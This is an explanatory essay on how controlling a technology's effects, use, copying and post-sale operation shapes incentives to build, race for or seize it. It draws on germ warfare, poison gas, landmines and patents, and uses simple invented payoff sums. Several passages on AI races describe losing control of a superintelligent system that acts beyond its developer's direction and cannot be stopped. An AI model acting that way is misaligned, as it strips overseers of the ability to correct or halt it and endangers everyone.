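# How the controllability of a technology shapes the incentives to build, race for or seize it

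## Four kinds of control and three decisions they affect

The controllability of a technology is how far people can direct what it does, decide who operates it, keep others from reproducing it, or restrict it after selling it. Governments and firms care about this because a technology they cannot control may harm them, and one they control closely may be worthless to a thief.

Blowback is harm that a technology does to its own user or the user's side. In 1942, during a campaign in the Chinese province of Zhejiang, the Japanese army's biological warfare units dropped cholera bacteria from aircraft into the battle zone, and Japanese troops then advanced into the contaminated area. Tsuneishi (2005), in *Unit 731 and the Japanese Imperial Army’s Biological Warfare Program*, reports more than 10,000 Japanese casualties and more than 1,700 deaths, mostly from cholera. The figures come from a Japanese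 medic captured by American forces in 1944, who thought the true number of deaths was higher. Tsuneishi gives no estimate of the Chinese dead.

The other weapon is an American nuclear bomb with a permissive action link, a coded lock that prevents arming without authorisation. The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety*, a handbook chapter, also describes a system that lets the crew wreck a warhead's essential components without an explosion, and another that destroys them automatically when it senses tampering. A thief who takes such a bomb but cannot get past these devices has some plutonium but not a working weapon.

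### What an owner can and cannot control

The lock on the bomb limits who can set it off but does nothing about fallout. A technology can allow any one kind of control without the others, so it helps to consider each kind separately.

*Control of effects* is the user's ability to make a technology do what the user intends, to the intended target, and then stop. A French landowner who wanted fewer rabbits on his property at Maillebois deliberately infected two of them with myxoma virus in June 1952. He chose when to release the virus and into which animals, but he could not control what happened next. The disease spread through western Europe despite strenuous efforts to stop it, cut the number of wild rabbits in France by an estimated 90 to 95%, and hurt farms that bred rabbits for meat and fur. Germ weapons pose the same problem. *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Grunden and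 Tuovinen, 2025) adopts a definition in which biological warfare agents depend for their effects on multiplying inside the victim. That ability to multiply makes a small quantity dangerous, and also makes it hard to stop once released.

*Control of use* is the owner's ability to prevent anyone unauthorised from operating the technology, including the owner's own staff, a thief or a captor. A passcode gives a phone's owner much of this control, but it doesn't stop another manufacturer from producing a very similar phone. Control of use also includes the owner's ability to operate the technology, which a phone's owner can lose by losing the passcode. The US Department of Energy's *Use Control*, a one-sentence official definition, calls for measures that allow timely authorised use of a nuclear explosive and measures that preclude or delay an unauthorised detonation.

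*Control of copying*, which economists call excludability, is the owner's ability to stop others reproducing the technology. A soft-drink company with a secret recipe has this control, even though it cannot decide who drinks a bottle once a shop has sold it. Secrecy and patents are the familiar ways to prevent copying, but sometimes a technology is so difficult to reproduce that neither is needed. *The Logic of Strategic Assets* (Ding and Dafoe, 2021) takes up the argument that the knowledge needed to make stealth fighters lies in the collective memory of large organisations, so a rival cannot get it by buying licences, stealing blueprints or even kidnapping engineers.

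*Control after transfer* is a supplier's ability to limit, degrade or disable a technology once a customer has it. For example, the seller of an electronic book can delete it from a reader's device years after the sale, though the seller can do little if the reader has photographed the pages. Control after transfer differs from the much older power to stop deliveries. Ding and Dafoe recount how Britain's blockade in the First World War hurt Germany by cutting it off from nitrates, an ingredient of explosives. Chile produced almost 80% of the world's supply, but its exporters could not have spoiled the nitrates already in German depots.

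The owner also may not know what a technology is for. A dual-use technology serves both civilian and military purposes. Ding and Dafoe give the example of optical fibre, which carries civilian data and also improves missile guidance. They also cite ARPAnet, an early computer network that the American military paid for and that led to the internet, which its planners had not foreseen. Writers on weapons control often use the term more narrowly, for equipment or data that could serve a legitimate laboratory or a weapons programme equally well. Grunden and Tuovinen note that buyers in some countries need an individual licence for such equipment. The licence is needed because control of use determines who operates a machine, but not what they do with it. Dual use also makes restraint harder, because a government that gives up the military version of a technology may have to give up part of the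 civilian one.

### Building, racing and seizing

Building here means developing or producing a technology at whatever pace suits the builder. A race is a competition in which being first is worth more than having the technology later, so actors make sacrifices to move faster. Seizure means taking a technology from its holder by force, theft or legal compulsion.

The answer to one of these questions does not settle the others. Ding and Dafoe give the example of the M240 machine gun, which infantry platoons badly need and most countries can easily make or buy. An army will want it but has no reason to hurry or to steal it. A rival has strong reason to want stealth aircraft and some reason to hurry, but by the argument above it would gain little from raiding the factory.

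A small sum helps to show where control enters. It is a home-made aid to reasoning, not a published model, and all its numbers are invented. Building is worth, to the owner,

e·a·V − (1 − e)·L − K

where V is the benefit from a technology that works as intended, e the chance that its effects stay controlled, and a the share of the benefit that copying leaves to the owner. L is the owner's loss if control fails and K the cost of building. Take V = 100, L = 200 and K = 20 throughout.

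| e | a | Benefit kept | Expected loss | Cost | Worth of building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.8 | 76 | 10 | 20 | 46 |
| 0.8 | 0.8 | 64 | 40 | 20 | 4 |
| 0.95 | 0.3 | 28.5 | 10 | 20 | −1.5 |

Poorer control of effects removes nearly all of the gain, and free copying turns it into a small loss. In the top row, a one-percentage-point drop in e lowers the gain by 2.8, while the same drop in a lowers it by only 0.95, because a drop in e both shrinks the benefit and raises the expected loss. That ratio shouldn't be given too much weight, because it comes from setting L at twice V. With L at 20, the two would matter about equally.

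L covers only what the *owner* suffers, so it leaves out the Chinese victims of the Zhejiang attacks unless the Japanese army cared about them. A technology can therefore be ruinous for the world and still look worthwhile to the person deciding. The value of a also depends on who is deciding. Ding and Dafoe point out that firms invest too little in foundational technologies because they do not capture all the spillovers, meaning the benefits that reach other firms and industries. A railway company gains only its own fares, whereas its country's government also gains from the factories and farms along the line. If the company's a is 0.3 and the nation's is 0.8, the project is worth −1.5 to the company, which declines it, and 46 to the government, which has a reason to pay for it. That reason weakens when the benefits spread abroad, as they do with basic medical research.

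For a captor the sum is shorter:

t·V − F

Here t is the chance that the captor can use what it takes, and F is the cost of taking it, including any retaliation by the victim. With F = 40, a captor with a 90% chance of being able to use the prize gains 50, one with a 10% chance loses 30, and the break-even point is t = 0.4. At t = 0.9, seizing (50) beats building under good conditions (46). A company whose product any thief can switch on is in roughly this position. A lock that lowered t to 0.5 would cut the thief's gain to 10 and make building the better choice.

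The short version leaves out the risk that a captor will also fail to control the technology's effects, which matters for germs and perhaps for AI. Suppose the captor has the same chance e of controlling the effects and faces the same loss L. With t = 0.9 and e = 0.95, seizing is then worth 0.9 × (95 − 10) − 40 = 36.5. With e = 0.8, it is worth 0.9 × (80 − 40) − 40 = −4. Poor control of effects therefore discourages theft to some extent, for the same reason that it discourages building the technology.

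Control after transfer has no letter of its own because it affects a buyer. A state that buys a technology benefits from it only while the supplier leaves it running, so the more the state doubts the supplier, the more attractive it finds building its own, even at a high K. Germany, for example, responded to the nitrate blockade by developing synthetic nitrogen. Ding and Dafoe remark that Germany might have lost the war much earlier without it.

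### The gap between first and second

The decision to race also depends on time, which neither sum includes. How much money an actor will spend to go faster, and how much risk it will take, for instance by skipping tests, depends on the gap between the payoffs for coming first and second. If the first to succeed gets 100 and the second gets 90, hurrying is worth at most 10, but if the second gets 10, it can be worth up to 90. Easy copying narrows the gap, since the runner-up soon has the same technology.

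Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, call this gap the winner's advantage and put it on a scale from 0, where the winner has no edge, to 1, where the winner takes all. A wide gap can make large risks look acceptable. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that officials would tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of an AI system if lagging behind a rival seemed unacceptable. This is conjecture, but a little behavioural evidence points the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who trailed in a simulated race were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, although they were playing a game and weren't responsible for a country.

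The potential loss matters as much as the prize, and it matters who suffers it. The cholera at Zhejiang made Japanese soldiers ill but did not affect Japan's more distant enemies. In AI, loss of control means that a system acts in ways its developer cannot direct or stop. Roussel and colleagues treat the harm from losing control of a superintelligent system as public, because it threatens developer and rival alike. A state that comes second in the race to build such a system may suffer the entire loss without having won the prize.

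Both sides would gain from mutual restraint, because neither can count on being safe as a bystander. But a state that holds back alone is still in danger if its rival presses on, so it may decide that it might as well be in front. Whether the incentive to hold back or to race is stronger depends on how large the danger is. For example, in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) find that racing prevails between two firms when the risk of a shared disaster is low and that a high risk rules out perpetual racing.

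### Believed control and real control

People make decisions based on how much control they think they have, but the outcome depends on how much they actually have. In the calculation above, a planner who believes that e is 0.95 expects a gain of 46 and builds. If e is really 0.7, the technology is worth −24.

Ishii Shiro, the army doctor who created Japan's germ warfare programme, revised his estimate of how easily disease could be spread on purpose. His units dropped plague-infected fleas on the city of Ningbo in October 1940 and killed 106 people, which Tsuneishi counts as a military failure given the risk to the low-flying bombers. The following February Ishii reported to a superior that deliberately spreading disease was "not as easy as some people think, and as I once thought". He seems to have learned that it was hard to start an epidemic. The difficulty of controlling whom it would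 infect became clear at Zhejiang in 1942, after which, Tsuneishi writes, the army general staff lost all confidence in biological weapons. When President Nixon renounced American biological weapons in 1969, he gave their uncontrollability as one of his reasons. But the rarity of germ warfare should not be attributed to control alone. Grunden and Tuovinen list technical limits and the weapons' problematic nature alongside deterrence and the treaties, and do not claim to know how much each contributed.

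The same distinction applies to thieves. A lock they don't know about won't deter them, even if it works perfectly and makes the theft pointless, while a well-known lock may deter people it could not have stopped. This is presumably why the Department of Defense wants its guards and barriers to discourage attackers *visibly*. Roussel and colleagues apply this to AI, arguing that states will respond to the perceived harm of losing control, and that this perceived harm is rising.

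Designers can also change a weapon's actual level of control. After Zhejiang, the Japanese designers looked for a weapon that would spare friendly troops. By the end of 1944 they had a bomb with a casing of unglazed pottery, which would break open with very little explosive and scatter live plague fleas at a distance from the attackers. This gave the attackers more control over where an attack began, but none over where the fleas or the plague went afterwards. Tsuneishi adds that only better communication among the troops could have prevented another Zhejiang.

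Nuclear weapon designers had more means of control available, but American designers still do not put every control feature on every weapon. Under what people in the trade call the "always/never rule", a nuclear weapon must always work when it is supposed to and never detonate when it is not. A coded lock helps meet the second requirement, but it is also one more part that must work when the President orders the weapon's use.

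## Weapons whose effects the user cannot direct

The armies that used poison gas in the First World War at first had little control over where it went. On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened thousands of cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas over the French lines. They had waited days for a suitable wind, because the wind on the Western Front blows mostly from the west, towards the German lines. The gas opened a wide gap in the French line, but the German commanders had treated the attack largely as an experiment and had few reserves ready, and the soldiers who did advance were wary of walking into their own gas.

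Five months later the British tried the same method at Loos, in northern France, in a light and shifting wind. In one sector the officer in charge of the gas cylinders judged the wind unsuitable, but his superiors ordered him to open them anyway. By the usual count, the British gas injured more than 2,000 British soldiers and killed seven.

From 1916 both sides increasingly fired gas in artillery shells, so that the cloud formed over the enemy's positions instead of in front of the attacker's own trenches. The wind could still blow the gas back, but it had usually thinned by the time it reached the attacker. Shells did less to control how long the gas stayed. Some of the later gases remained on the ground for days, and an army that used them had to keep its own men out of the area too.

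Armies kept using gas in the First World War even though it could blow back on their own troops. By the usual estimates, it injured more than a million people and killed about 90,000. In *Biological warfare*, a 2000 book review in Issues in Science and Technology, the arms control scholar Jonathan Tucker describes how the science writer Ed Regis disputes the common argument that armies avoid germ weapons because the weapons depend too much on the weather. Regis argues that gas depended on the weather just as much, and armies still used it heavily.

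Governments agreed not to use gas long before they agreed not to own it. Grunden and Tuovinen attribute the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which prohibited the use of chemical and biological weapons, to the horror gas had caused in the First World War. But as Zanders (2025) points out in *The 1925 Geneva Protocol*, the Protocol belonged to the laws of war and did not itself stop anyone from acquiring or stockpiling such weapons. A government could still build a stock in case it needed to retaliate. The United States had signed the Protocol but still had not ratified it in 1969, when it reconsidered its own biological weapons.

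### The American review of 1969

The American germ warfare programme began during the Second World War, when intelligence officers wrongly believed that Germany had one. About 4,000 people worked on it by 1945, according to *United States Biological Overview* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American non-profit. The programme grew during the 1950s and 1960s, and the armed forces dropped their policy of using germs only in retaliation. In the 1960s, some planners saw germ and chemical weapons as a way to deter a Soviet attack on Europe without resorting to nuclear weapons.

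Melvin Laird, President Nixon's Secretary of Defense, asked for a review of chemical and biological weapons policy in April 1969. The immediate concern was chemical weapons. Nerve gas from an army test site in Utah had killed thousands of sheep the year before, and the public had learned that the armed forces were dumping old chemical weapons at sea. The Office of the Historian's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention*, a State Department list of declassified papers, includes the minutes of a staff meeting at which Laird objected to the abbreviation "CBW" because he thought it lumped together two separate programmes. By the end of the year the government had given up the biological weapons programme and kept the chemical one.

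The Defense Department was late with its part of the study, so Henry Kissinger, the national security adviser, extended the deadline to 5 October. Britain and the Soviet Union had both proposed bans, and Charles Yost, the American ambassador to the United Nations, warned Kissinger that his delegation would be in considerable difficulty if the United States still had no position.

By late October the National Security Council staff had condensed the argument into a ten-page paper, *Analytical Summary Prepared by the National Security Council Staff* (Office of the Historian). The paper described germ weapons as highly toxic, "relatively uncontrollable", relatively unreliable and relatively inexpensive. The staff used "uncontrollable" to mean that nobody could be confident of confining the effects, even within a large target area.

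The staff concluded that lethal germ weapons had "no clearly defined military utility", but poor control was only part of the reason. The weapons would probably be redundant in an all-out nuclear war. They were also slow, since American forces would have to detect an attack, strike back, and then wait for the enemy's population to fall ill. The staff thought incapacitating germs might give an advantage, but only to a country that struck first against an unprepared enemy that could not escalate.

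They set out four policies:

| Policy | Political cost, in the staff's view | Who supported it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep a full capability, including lethal agents | Unacceptable | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Keep incapacitating agents only | High | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Research for offence and defence | High | Possibly the Joint Chiefs of Staff |
| Research for defence only | None stated | The Office of the Secretary of Defense and all other agencies except the Joint Chiefs |

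The words "except JCS" in the last row are a handwritten addition to the typescript. According to NTI, the Joint Chiefs, who lead the American armed services, considered germ weapons reliable and important for deterrence. The President's scientific advisers thought them unreliable and useless, and the State Department favoured giving them up. Defense Secretary Laird sided with the scientists and diplomats, so the Joint Chiefs had lost the support of their own department.

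At the end of October, senior officials sent the main study back for more work. According to minutes from the Nixon Library (2019), they wanted its eleven issues regrouped under germ weapons, chemical weapons and the Geneva Protocol, and a clearer distinction between offensive and defensive research. The full Council met on 18 November. A week later Nixon announced that the United States would renounce germ weapons and confine its research to defence, citing the weapons' "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences". Kissinger's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35* turned this into orders and required an annual review of the remaining research. By May 1972 the army had destroyed its stocks.

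Nixon promised not to use chemical weapons first but kept a stock for retaliation. The United States had about 30,000 tons of lethal agents. The Council staff's comparison of chemical and biological weapons suggests why he kept them. Nerve agents act very quickly and only where an army delivers them in quantity, which suits a battlefield. Retaliating with them would also force the enemy to fight in the same cumbersome masks and protective clothing that its own attack had forced on American troops. Biological weapons could not do this because the diseases they cause take days to appear.

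### Why the United States gave them up

There are good grounds for doubting Nixon's public reason, which Tucker, in Issues in Science and Technology, calls "demonstrably false". In extensive field trials, the agents behaved fairly predictably in a wide range of conditions, which suggested that the weapons could work. None of the agents in the American stockpile spread from person to person, so they could not have caused the global epidemics that Nixon mentioned. This evidence gives some support to the Joint Chiefs' position.

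The trials don't fully answer the Council staff's objection, because a cloud that behaves predictably on average can still drift over an allied town on the night it is used. The staff also made the objection in a top-secret paper, which was not written to impress a foreign audience. So it seems that at least some officials really did think the weapons were hard to control.

Concern about controlling a weapon's effects does not fully explain why Nixon also gave up toxins in February 1970. Toxins are poisons that living things produce. Because they don't multiply in the victim, he could have kept them if control had been his only concern. The Defense Department argued that they were chemical weapons and that the ban should not cover them. The State Department answered that the toxins in question came from bacteria, and that producing them took much the same equipment as producing germ weapons.

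Nuclear weapons reduced the need for germ weapons, but the United States had had them since 1945 and had spent much of the time since expanding its germ programme. Public pressure better explains the timing of Nixon's decision. He was under heavy criticism for using tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and both Tucker and NTI think he hoped to deflect it. Yet the critics were angry about chemicals, as were the people who had heard about the sheep, and Nixon gave up germ weapons instead. I can only guess at his reasons, but the Council staff's paper makes it fairly clear that, of the two programmes, almost nobody outside the Joint Chiefs would miss the germ programme.

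Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, argued against biological weapons because they were cheap, an objection that does not depend on their being hard to control. In the early 1960s, while working for the US government's arms control agency, he visited Fort Detrick, the army's germ warfare laboratory in Maryland. In *How to Ban Biological Weapons*, a Statecraft interview, he recalls asking his guide why the army made anthrax there. The guide replied that it would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson thought this was a reason to stop. According to Cross and Klotz in *Perspectives on the Biological Weapons Convention*, he reasoned that the United States should want war to be too expensive for anyone else.

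A rich country benefits when the most destructive weapons are expensive, because most others cannot afford them. If it develops a cheap one, others can copy it, or at least learn that such a weapon is worth having. Owners of cyber tools have since faced a similar problem when their tools leaked.

The calculation in the previous section leaves out the risk that building a weapon makes an enemy more likely to get it too. In its most favourable case, building was worth 46. Suppose that an American programme makes some enemy 30 percentage points more likely to get the same weapon, and that facing such an enemy would mean a loss of 200 for the United States. The expected loss is 60, so the programme is now worth −14, even though the chance of controlling the weapon's effects is still 95%. If the weapon were more effective, the loss from facing it would be larger.

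Meselson therefore did not need to claim that germ weapons were useless, and he told PBS's *Plague War* that the idea that he and his colleagues had thought so was a myth. They had told the President that the weapons would give others the power to destroy whole countries, a power the United States already had in its nuclear arsenal. "Why pioneer it for other people?" he asked. Meselson's *Behind the Nixon Policy for Chemical and Biological Warfare* argued that American conduct could decisively affect whether others took up such weapons.

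Kissinger knew Meselson from Harvard and passed his reports to Nixon, who found the argument convincing, according to Cross and Klotz. But there is little direct evidence of Nixon's thinking. The National Security Archive, a research library of declassified documents in Washington, notes that neither he nor Kissinger mentions the decision in his memoirs. And if Nixon accepted Meselson's argument, he had a reason to call the weapons useless in public whether or not he believed it, since praising them would have advertised them. Tucker suspects that Nixon called them useless for this reason.

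These explanations account for different parts of the decision, so they conflict less than they may seem to. Public anger explains why the government held a review in 1969. Most agencies saw little to lose in giving up biological weapons because the country already had nuclear weapons, and biological weapons were slow to act and might be hard to control. Meselson's argument best explains why Nixon publicly renounced the weapons, and included toxins, instead of letting the programme shrink quietly.

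### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union also had nuclear weapons, and its scientists worked with the same hard-to-control organisms. Yet it enlarged its germ weapons programme after joining the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning the development, production and stockpiling of such weapons. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a network of institutes that the government set up in the early 1970s and presented as civilian. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, who left for the United States in 1992, estimated that more than 60,000 people worked on germ weapons at the programme's peak in the late 1980s. The figure comes from a defector, but even half of it would be several times the American programme's workforce in 1945.

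Historians offer several reasons why the Soviet Union pursued biological weapons after Nixon renounced them. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas's *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (2012) describes Soviet officials who assumed that the renunciation was a trick and that the Americans had moved their work somewhere secret. The former diplomat Raymond Garthoff has argued that American double agents may have encouraged this belief by passing on false reports. Soviet biologists also stood to gain, because political interference had badly damaged Soviet genetics and the prospect of new weapons persuaded the leadership to pay for modern molecular biology.

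Cheating was also unlikely to be punished. The treaty had no inspection system, and its chief American negotiator, James Leonard, called it a gentleman's agreement. An interviewee told PBS that Western governments had no firm evidence of a violation until 1989. Because the Soviet Union cheated in secret, other states could not follow its example, so it avoided part of the harm that worried Meselson.

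The Soviet biological weapons programme also harmed Soviet citizens. Between 66 and 300 people died of anthrax in the city of Sverdlovsk in April and May 1979, according to Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*. The authorities seized doctors' records and blamed contaminated meat. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged that the military was responsible, and a team that included Meselson later found that most of the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of a military laboratory. A democratic government might have had to give up its programme after such an accident. The Soviet leadership could hide it, so the people who made the decisions suffered little of the harm done to the people of Sverdlovsk.

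The work continued until at least 1992. Vladimir Pasechnik, one of the programme's scientists, defected to Britain in 1989, and the British and American governments confronted Moscow in May 1990. Yeltsin renounced the programme in April 1992.

Regis takes the Soviet violation as proof that Nixon had been naive. Tucker finds this too harsh, because he thinks many more states would have wanted germ weapons if the United States had kept its own. His counterfactual can't be tested, but the two claims are compatible. Nixon's example could have discouraged countries still deciding whether the weapons were worth having, without persuading a rival that thought he was lying.

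### Mines that outlast the battle

An anti-personnel mine, unlike a germ, stays roughly where its user puts it, but nobody chooses who will step on it or when. It remains dangerous after the war has ended. *Landmine Monitor 2025*, an annual survey by campaigners for a ban, counted more than 6,000 people killed or injured by mines and other leftover explosives in 2024, the great majority of them civilians.

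Designers can restore some control by making mines that stop working after a time. A 1996 protocol to the UN convention on conventional weapons requires this of mines scattered by aircraft or artillery. No more than 10% may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still function after 120 days. The United States has favoured such designs. When it agreed in November 2024 to send anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, officials said the mines ran on batteries and would become inert within four hours to two weeks.

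The Ottawa treaty of 1997 bans the use, stockpiling, production and transfer of anti-personnel mines, including those that deactivate on a timer. A timer limits how long a mine is dangerous, but until it runs out, a child can set off the mine as easily as a soldier can. More than 160 states joined the treaty, but the United States, Russia and China did not.

Five members that border Russia have since left the treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave formal notice on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so they left on 27 December 2025, 10 January 2026 and 20 February 2026 respectively. In March 2025 the defence ministers of Poland and the three Baltic states had said that the military threat to NATO members bordering Russia and Belarus had grown significantly, and that they wanted their troops to have more freedom in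 choosing how to defend their territory. Finland's government also cited Russia. Under the treaty, a state that is fighting when the six months end cannot leave until the conflict is over. Ukraine, which was already at war, announced in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty's operation instead, which the treaty does not provide for.

These governments thought that mines had become more valuable, though none claimed that they had become easier to direct. The earlier sum shows how a higher benefit can reverse a decision. Suppose the chance of controlling the effects is only 0.7, the loss from failure is still 200 and the cost is still 20. Suppose also that copying does not reduce the benefit, since a minefield still blocks an invader who has mines of his own. If the benefit is 100, laying mines is worth 70 − 60 − 20 = −10. If fear of invasion raises the benefit to 150, laying them is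 worth 105 − 60 − 20 = 25.

A country that lays mines on its own territory can also limit the harm more easily, because it can fence and map the minefields and clear them later, though clearance is slow and never perfect. The mines still put its citizens at risk, but those citizens would also suffer in an invasion.

### When poor control is useful

Sometimes an actor wants events to be partly outside its control. Thomas Schelling, an American economist, explained why in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), in a chapter on "the threat that leaves something to chance". A threat to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be suicidal. A threat to do something that *might* lead to war is easier to believe. Schelling compared this to two people in a rowing boat. If one threatens to tip the boat over unless the other rows, the other may well not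 believe it, but rocking the boat so that it might tip over is more persuasive.

Suppose that each side would lose 100 in a war, and that a rival is trying to take something worth 10 to itself and 20 to the defender. The defender can't credibly threaten to start a war, because it would rather lose 20 than 100. But it can mobilise its forces and create a crisis with a 15% chance of accidental war. Its expected loss is then 15, which is better than conceding, provided that the rival backs down. The rival has good reason to do so, because even if it were sure of winning the dispute without a war, pressing on would be worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5. Any chance of war between about 9% and 20% gives the same result.

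The defender needs the uncertainty because nobody would believe that it would deliberately choose war. This works only if the rival knows about the danger and the danger subsides when the rival gives way. Giving way would not end the danger from a contagious disease that someone had already released, or from an out-of-control AI system that nobody could stop.

Soviet leaders feared that accurate American missiles launched from submarines might kill them before they could order retaliation. To make retaliation possible anyway, they gave up some control over nuclear launches with Perimeter, a system that entered service in 1985 and that Western writers often call Dead Hand. According to Valery Yarynich, one of its developers, Perimeter lay semi-dormant until a senior official switched it on in a crisis. Its sensors then monitored Soviet territory for signs of nuclear explosions. If they detected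 any and the communication links to the General Staff were also dead, the system passed launch authority to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

It is uncertain how much of this was automatic. In the early 1990s one former Soviet general described a system that would fire every missile without human help, while another said the leadership had considered one and rejected it as too dangerous. More recent accounts mostly agree with Yarynich that people in the bunker made the final decision.

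Unlike Schelling's crisis, Perimeter was supposed to make retaliation more certain. Yarynich thought that this also made Soviet leaders safer to deal with. A leader who received an ambiguous warning of attack could switch the system on and wait, knowing that his own death would not prevent a response. Without it, he might have felt that he had to fire at once. This benefit did not depend on the Americans knowing about Perimeter, but deterrence did, and the Soviet Union kept the system secret. The first detailed public accounts appeared only in 1993. Russian politicians have since been more open about it. Dmitry Medvedev, a former president, alluded to Dead Hand in a public quarrel with Donald Trump in 2025, and Trump responded that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move.

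### Who accepts the danger

In the 1970s Jean de Villiers, a government chemist, advised South Africa that strong sunlight and long dry spells would make biological weapons ineffective there and that they offered the country no advantage. He made an exception for limited clandestine use. In 1981 the government began a programme. The weapons had not changed, but the government now faced an uprising at home, and Cross and Klotz describe how it supplied biological agents to covert units, mostly for assassinations. Killing one opponent depends far less on wind and weather than attacking an army does, and it poses less danger to the attacker.

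Other groups may not care about the danger. With a 30% chance of controlling the effects and the earlier figures for benefit, loss and cost, a weapon is worth 30 − 140 − 20 = −130 to a government that cares about blowback, and 30 − 20 = 10 to a group that does not. A sect that hopes for the end of the world might even count the blowback as a gain. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese sect with apocalyptic beliefs, was willing to take the risk. It had money and trained scientists and tried to spread disease in the early 1990s, but its members lacked the skill, and the attempts are not known to have killed anyone. The sect turned to nerve gas, with which it murdered 13 people on the Tokyo underground in 1995. Cross and Klotz consider terrorists the chief remaining biological threat, though they concede that there is little public information about terrorists' current interest in biological weapons.

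The historian Seth Carus, whose figures Cross and Klotz report, found that 15 countries certainly had germ weapons programmes between 1915 and 2015 and that eight more probably or possibly did. Few of the known programmes lasted long. The United States and Britain ended theirs after studying what the weapons were good for, at a time when both had nuclear weapons to deter an attack.

Poor control of effects made these weapons easier to give up, but it cannot explain why some governments stopped and others continued, since the Soviet Union faced the same difficulty and carried on. The governments that gave them up had an alternative and believed that restraint would put them at little disadvantage. Those that built or returned to them generally expected an enemy to have the weapon whatever they did, as the Soviet leadership did and as Russia's neighbours now do with mines, or had a use for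 it in which the harm would fall on other people. These differences do not explain every case. Norway, where diplomats agreed the text of the Ottawa treaty, also borders Russia and belongs to NATO, but it has remained in the treaty.

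## Technologies that rivals can copy

Meselson feared that an enemy would copy an American weapon and use it against the United States. Firms also have reason to fear copying, because a rival that copies a product pays for little of the research and can undercut the original's price. A firm that expects this may decide not to do the research.

Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, treated an invention as information. Information is costly to discover but cheap to pass on, so the first buyer can reproduce it and compete with the seller. It is also hard to sell, because buyers can't judge its value without seeing it, and once they have seen it they no longer need to pay. Patents help, but using an invention reveals at least part of it, and employees take what they know to their next job.

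Arrow gives the example of someone who discovers, after many tests, that a certain metal resists heat. A patent might let the discoverer charge the metal's users. But another inventor may use the finding as a hint and test chemically related metals, and no workable patent law could make him pay for that. Arrow concludes that private firms invest too little in research, and least of all in basic research, which is mainly useful to other researchers.

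Better protection only partly solves the problem, because society gains most from an invention when everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on. An inventor who charges only that much makes no profit. Arrow therefore thought that governments, or other bodies that don't need to make a profit, should pay for some research.

He also showed that the strength of the incentive depends on who the inventor is. Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from 10 to 8, and customers buy 100 units at a price of 10, with demand falling steadily to zero at a price of 20. If many firms compete to make the product, an outside inventor with a perfect patent can charge them 2 a unit and earn 200. A monopolist would already earn 250 without the invention and 360 with it, a gain of only 110. A firm that dominates the old technology may therefore be slower to pay for the new one,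 even if nobody can copy it.

Underinvestment isn't inevitable, however. Winter (2006), in *The Logic of Appropriability*, points out that an invention is worth making whenever the inventor's share of the benefit exceeds the cost (a·V > K in the earlier notation, ignoring the chance of failure). If an invention is worth 1,000 and costs 20, an inventor who keeps only 5% of the benefit still gains 30. Copying also takes time, and the inventor can charge a higher price until the copies arrive.

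### What firms use instead of patents

In *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of a 1986 paper, the economist David Teece asks how firms profit from inventions that the law protects poorly. He starts with cases in which the inventor lost. The British company EMI developed the CAT scanner, which he calls the greatest advance in radiology since the discovery of X-rays, and introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead to later entrants, and by the eighth year it had left the business.

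Some inventors can rely on secrecy. The recipe for Coca-Cola syrup is hard to work out from the drink, but anyone who reads about the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning the best use of resources, can use it. Secrecy works better when the knowledge is tacit, meaning a skill that people can't easily write down.

Other inventors depend on what Teece calls complementary assets, such as factories, sales staff and repair shops, which a firm needs to make money from an invention. When many firms can copy the invention, most of the profit goes to whoever owns the assets that are hard to copy. IBM's personal computer of 1981 contained little advanced technology, but IBM had shipped more than 500,000 by the end of 1984. Royal Crown, a small drinks company, sold the first canned cola and the first diet cola, but gained little from either because Coca-Cola and Pepsi followed almost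 at once.

Two large surveys asked American research managers which protections work. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) reports answers from 650 managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey of 1,478 laboratories, which asked what percentage of recent innovations each protection had been effective for. Both surveys distinguished new products from new processes (ways of making things).

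| Protection | Levin and colleagues, products (1–7) | Processes (1–7) | Cohen and colleagues, products (%) | Processes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents that prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35 | 23 |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51 | 51 |
| Lead time | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53 | 38 |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43 | 31 |
| Manufacturing ability | not asked | not asked | 46 | 43 |

Patents ranked near the bottom in both surveys. Drugs were the main exception, and managers in the earlier survey rated product patents on them at 6.5. Levin and colleagues suggest that this is because a court can easily tell whether two molecules are identical, but not whether parts of two complicated machines do the same job in the same way.

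Secrecy rose from last place among ways to protect products in the first survey to joint first in the second. Cohen and colleagues don't know why, but they doubt that differences between the surveys' questions explain the rise. Mezzanotti and Simcoe used US Census surveys from 2008 to 2015 and found that most firms still considered trade secrecy the most important way to protect their intellectual property.

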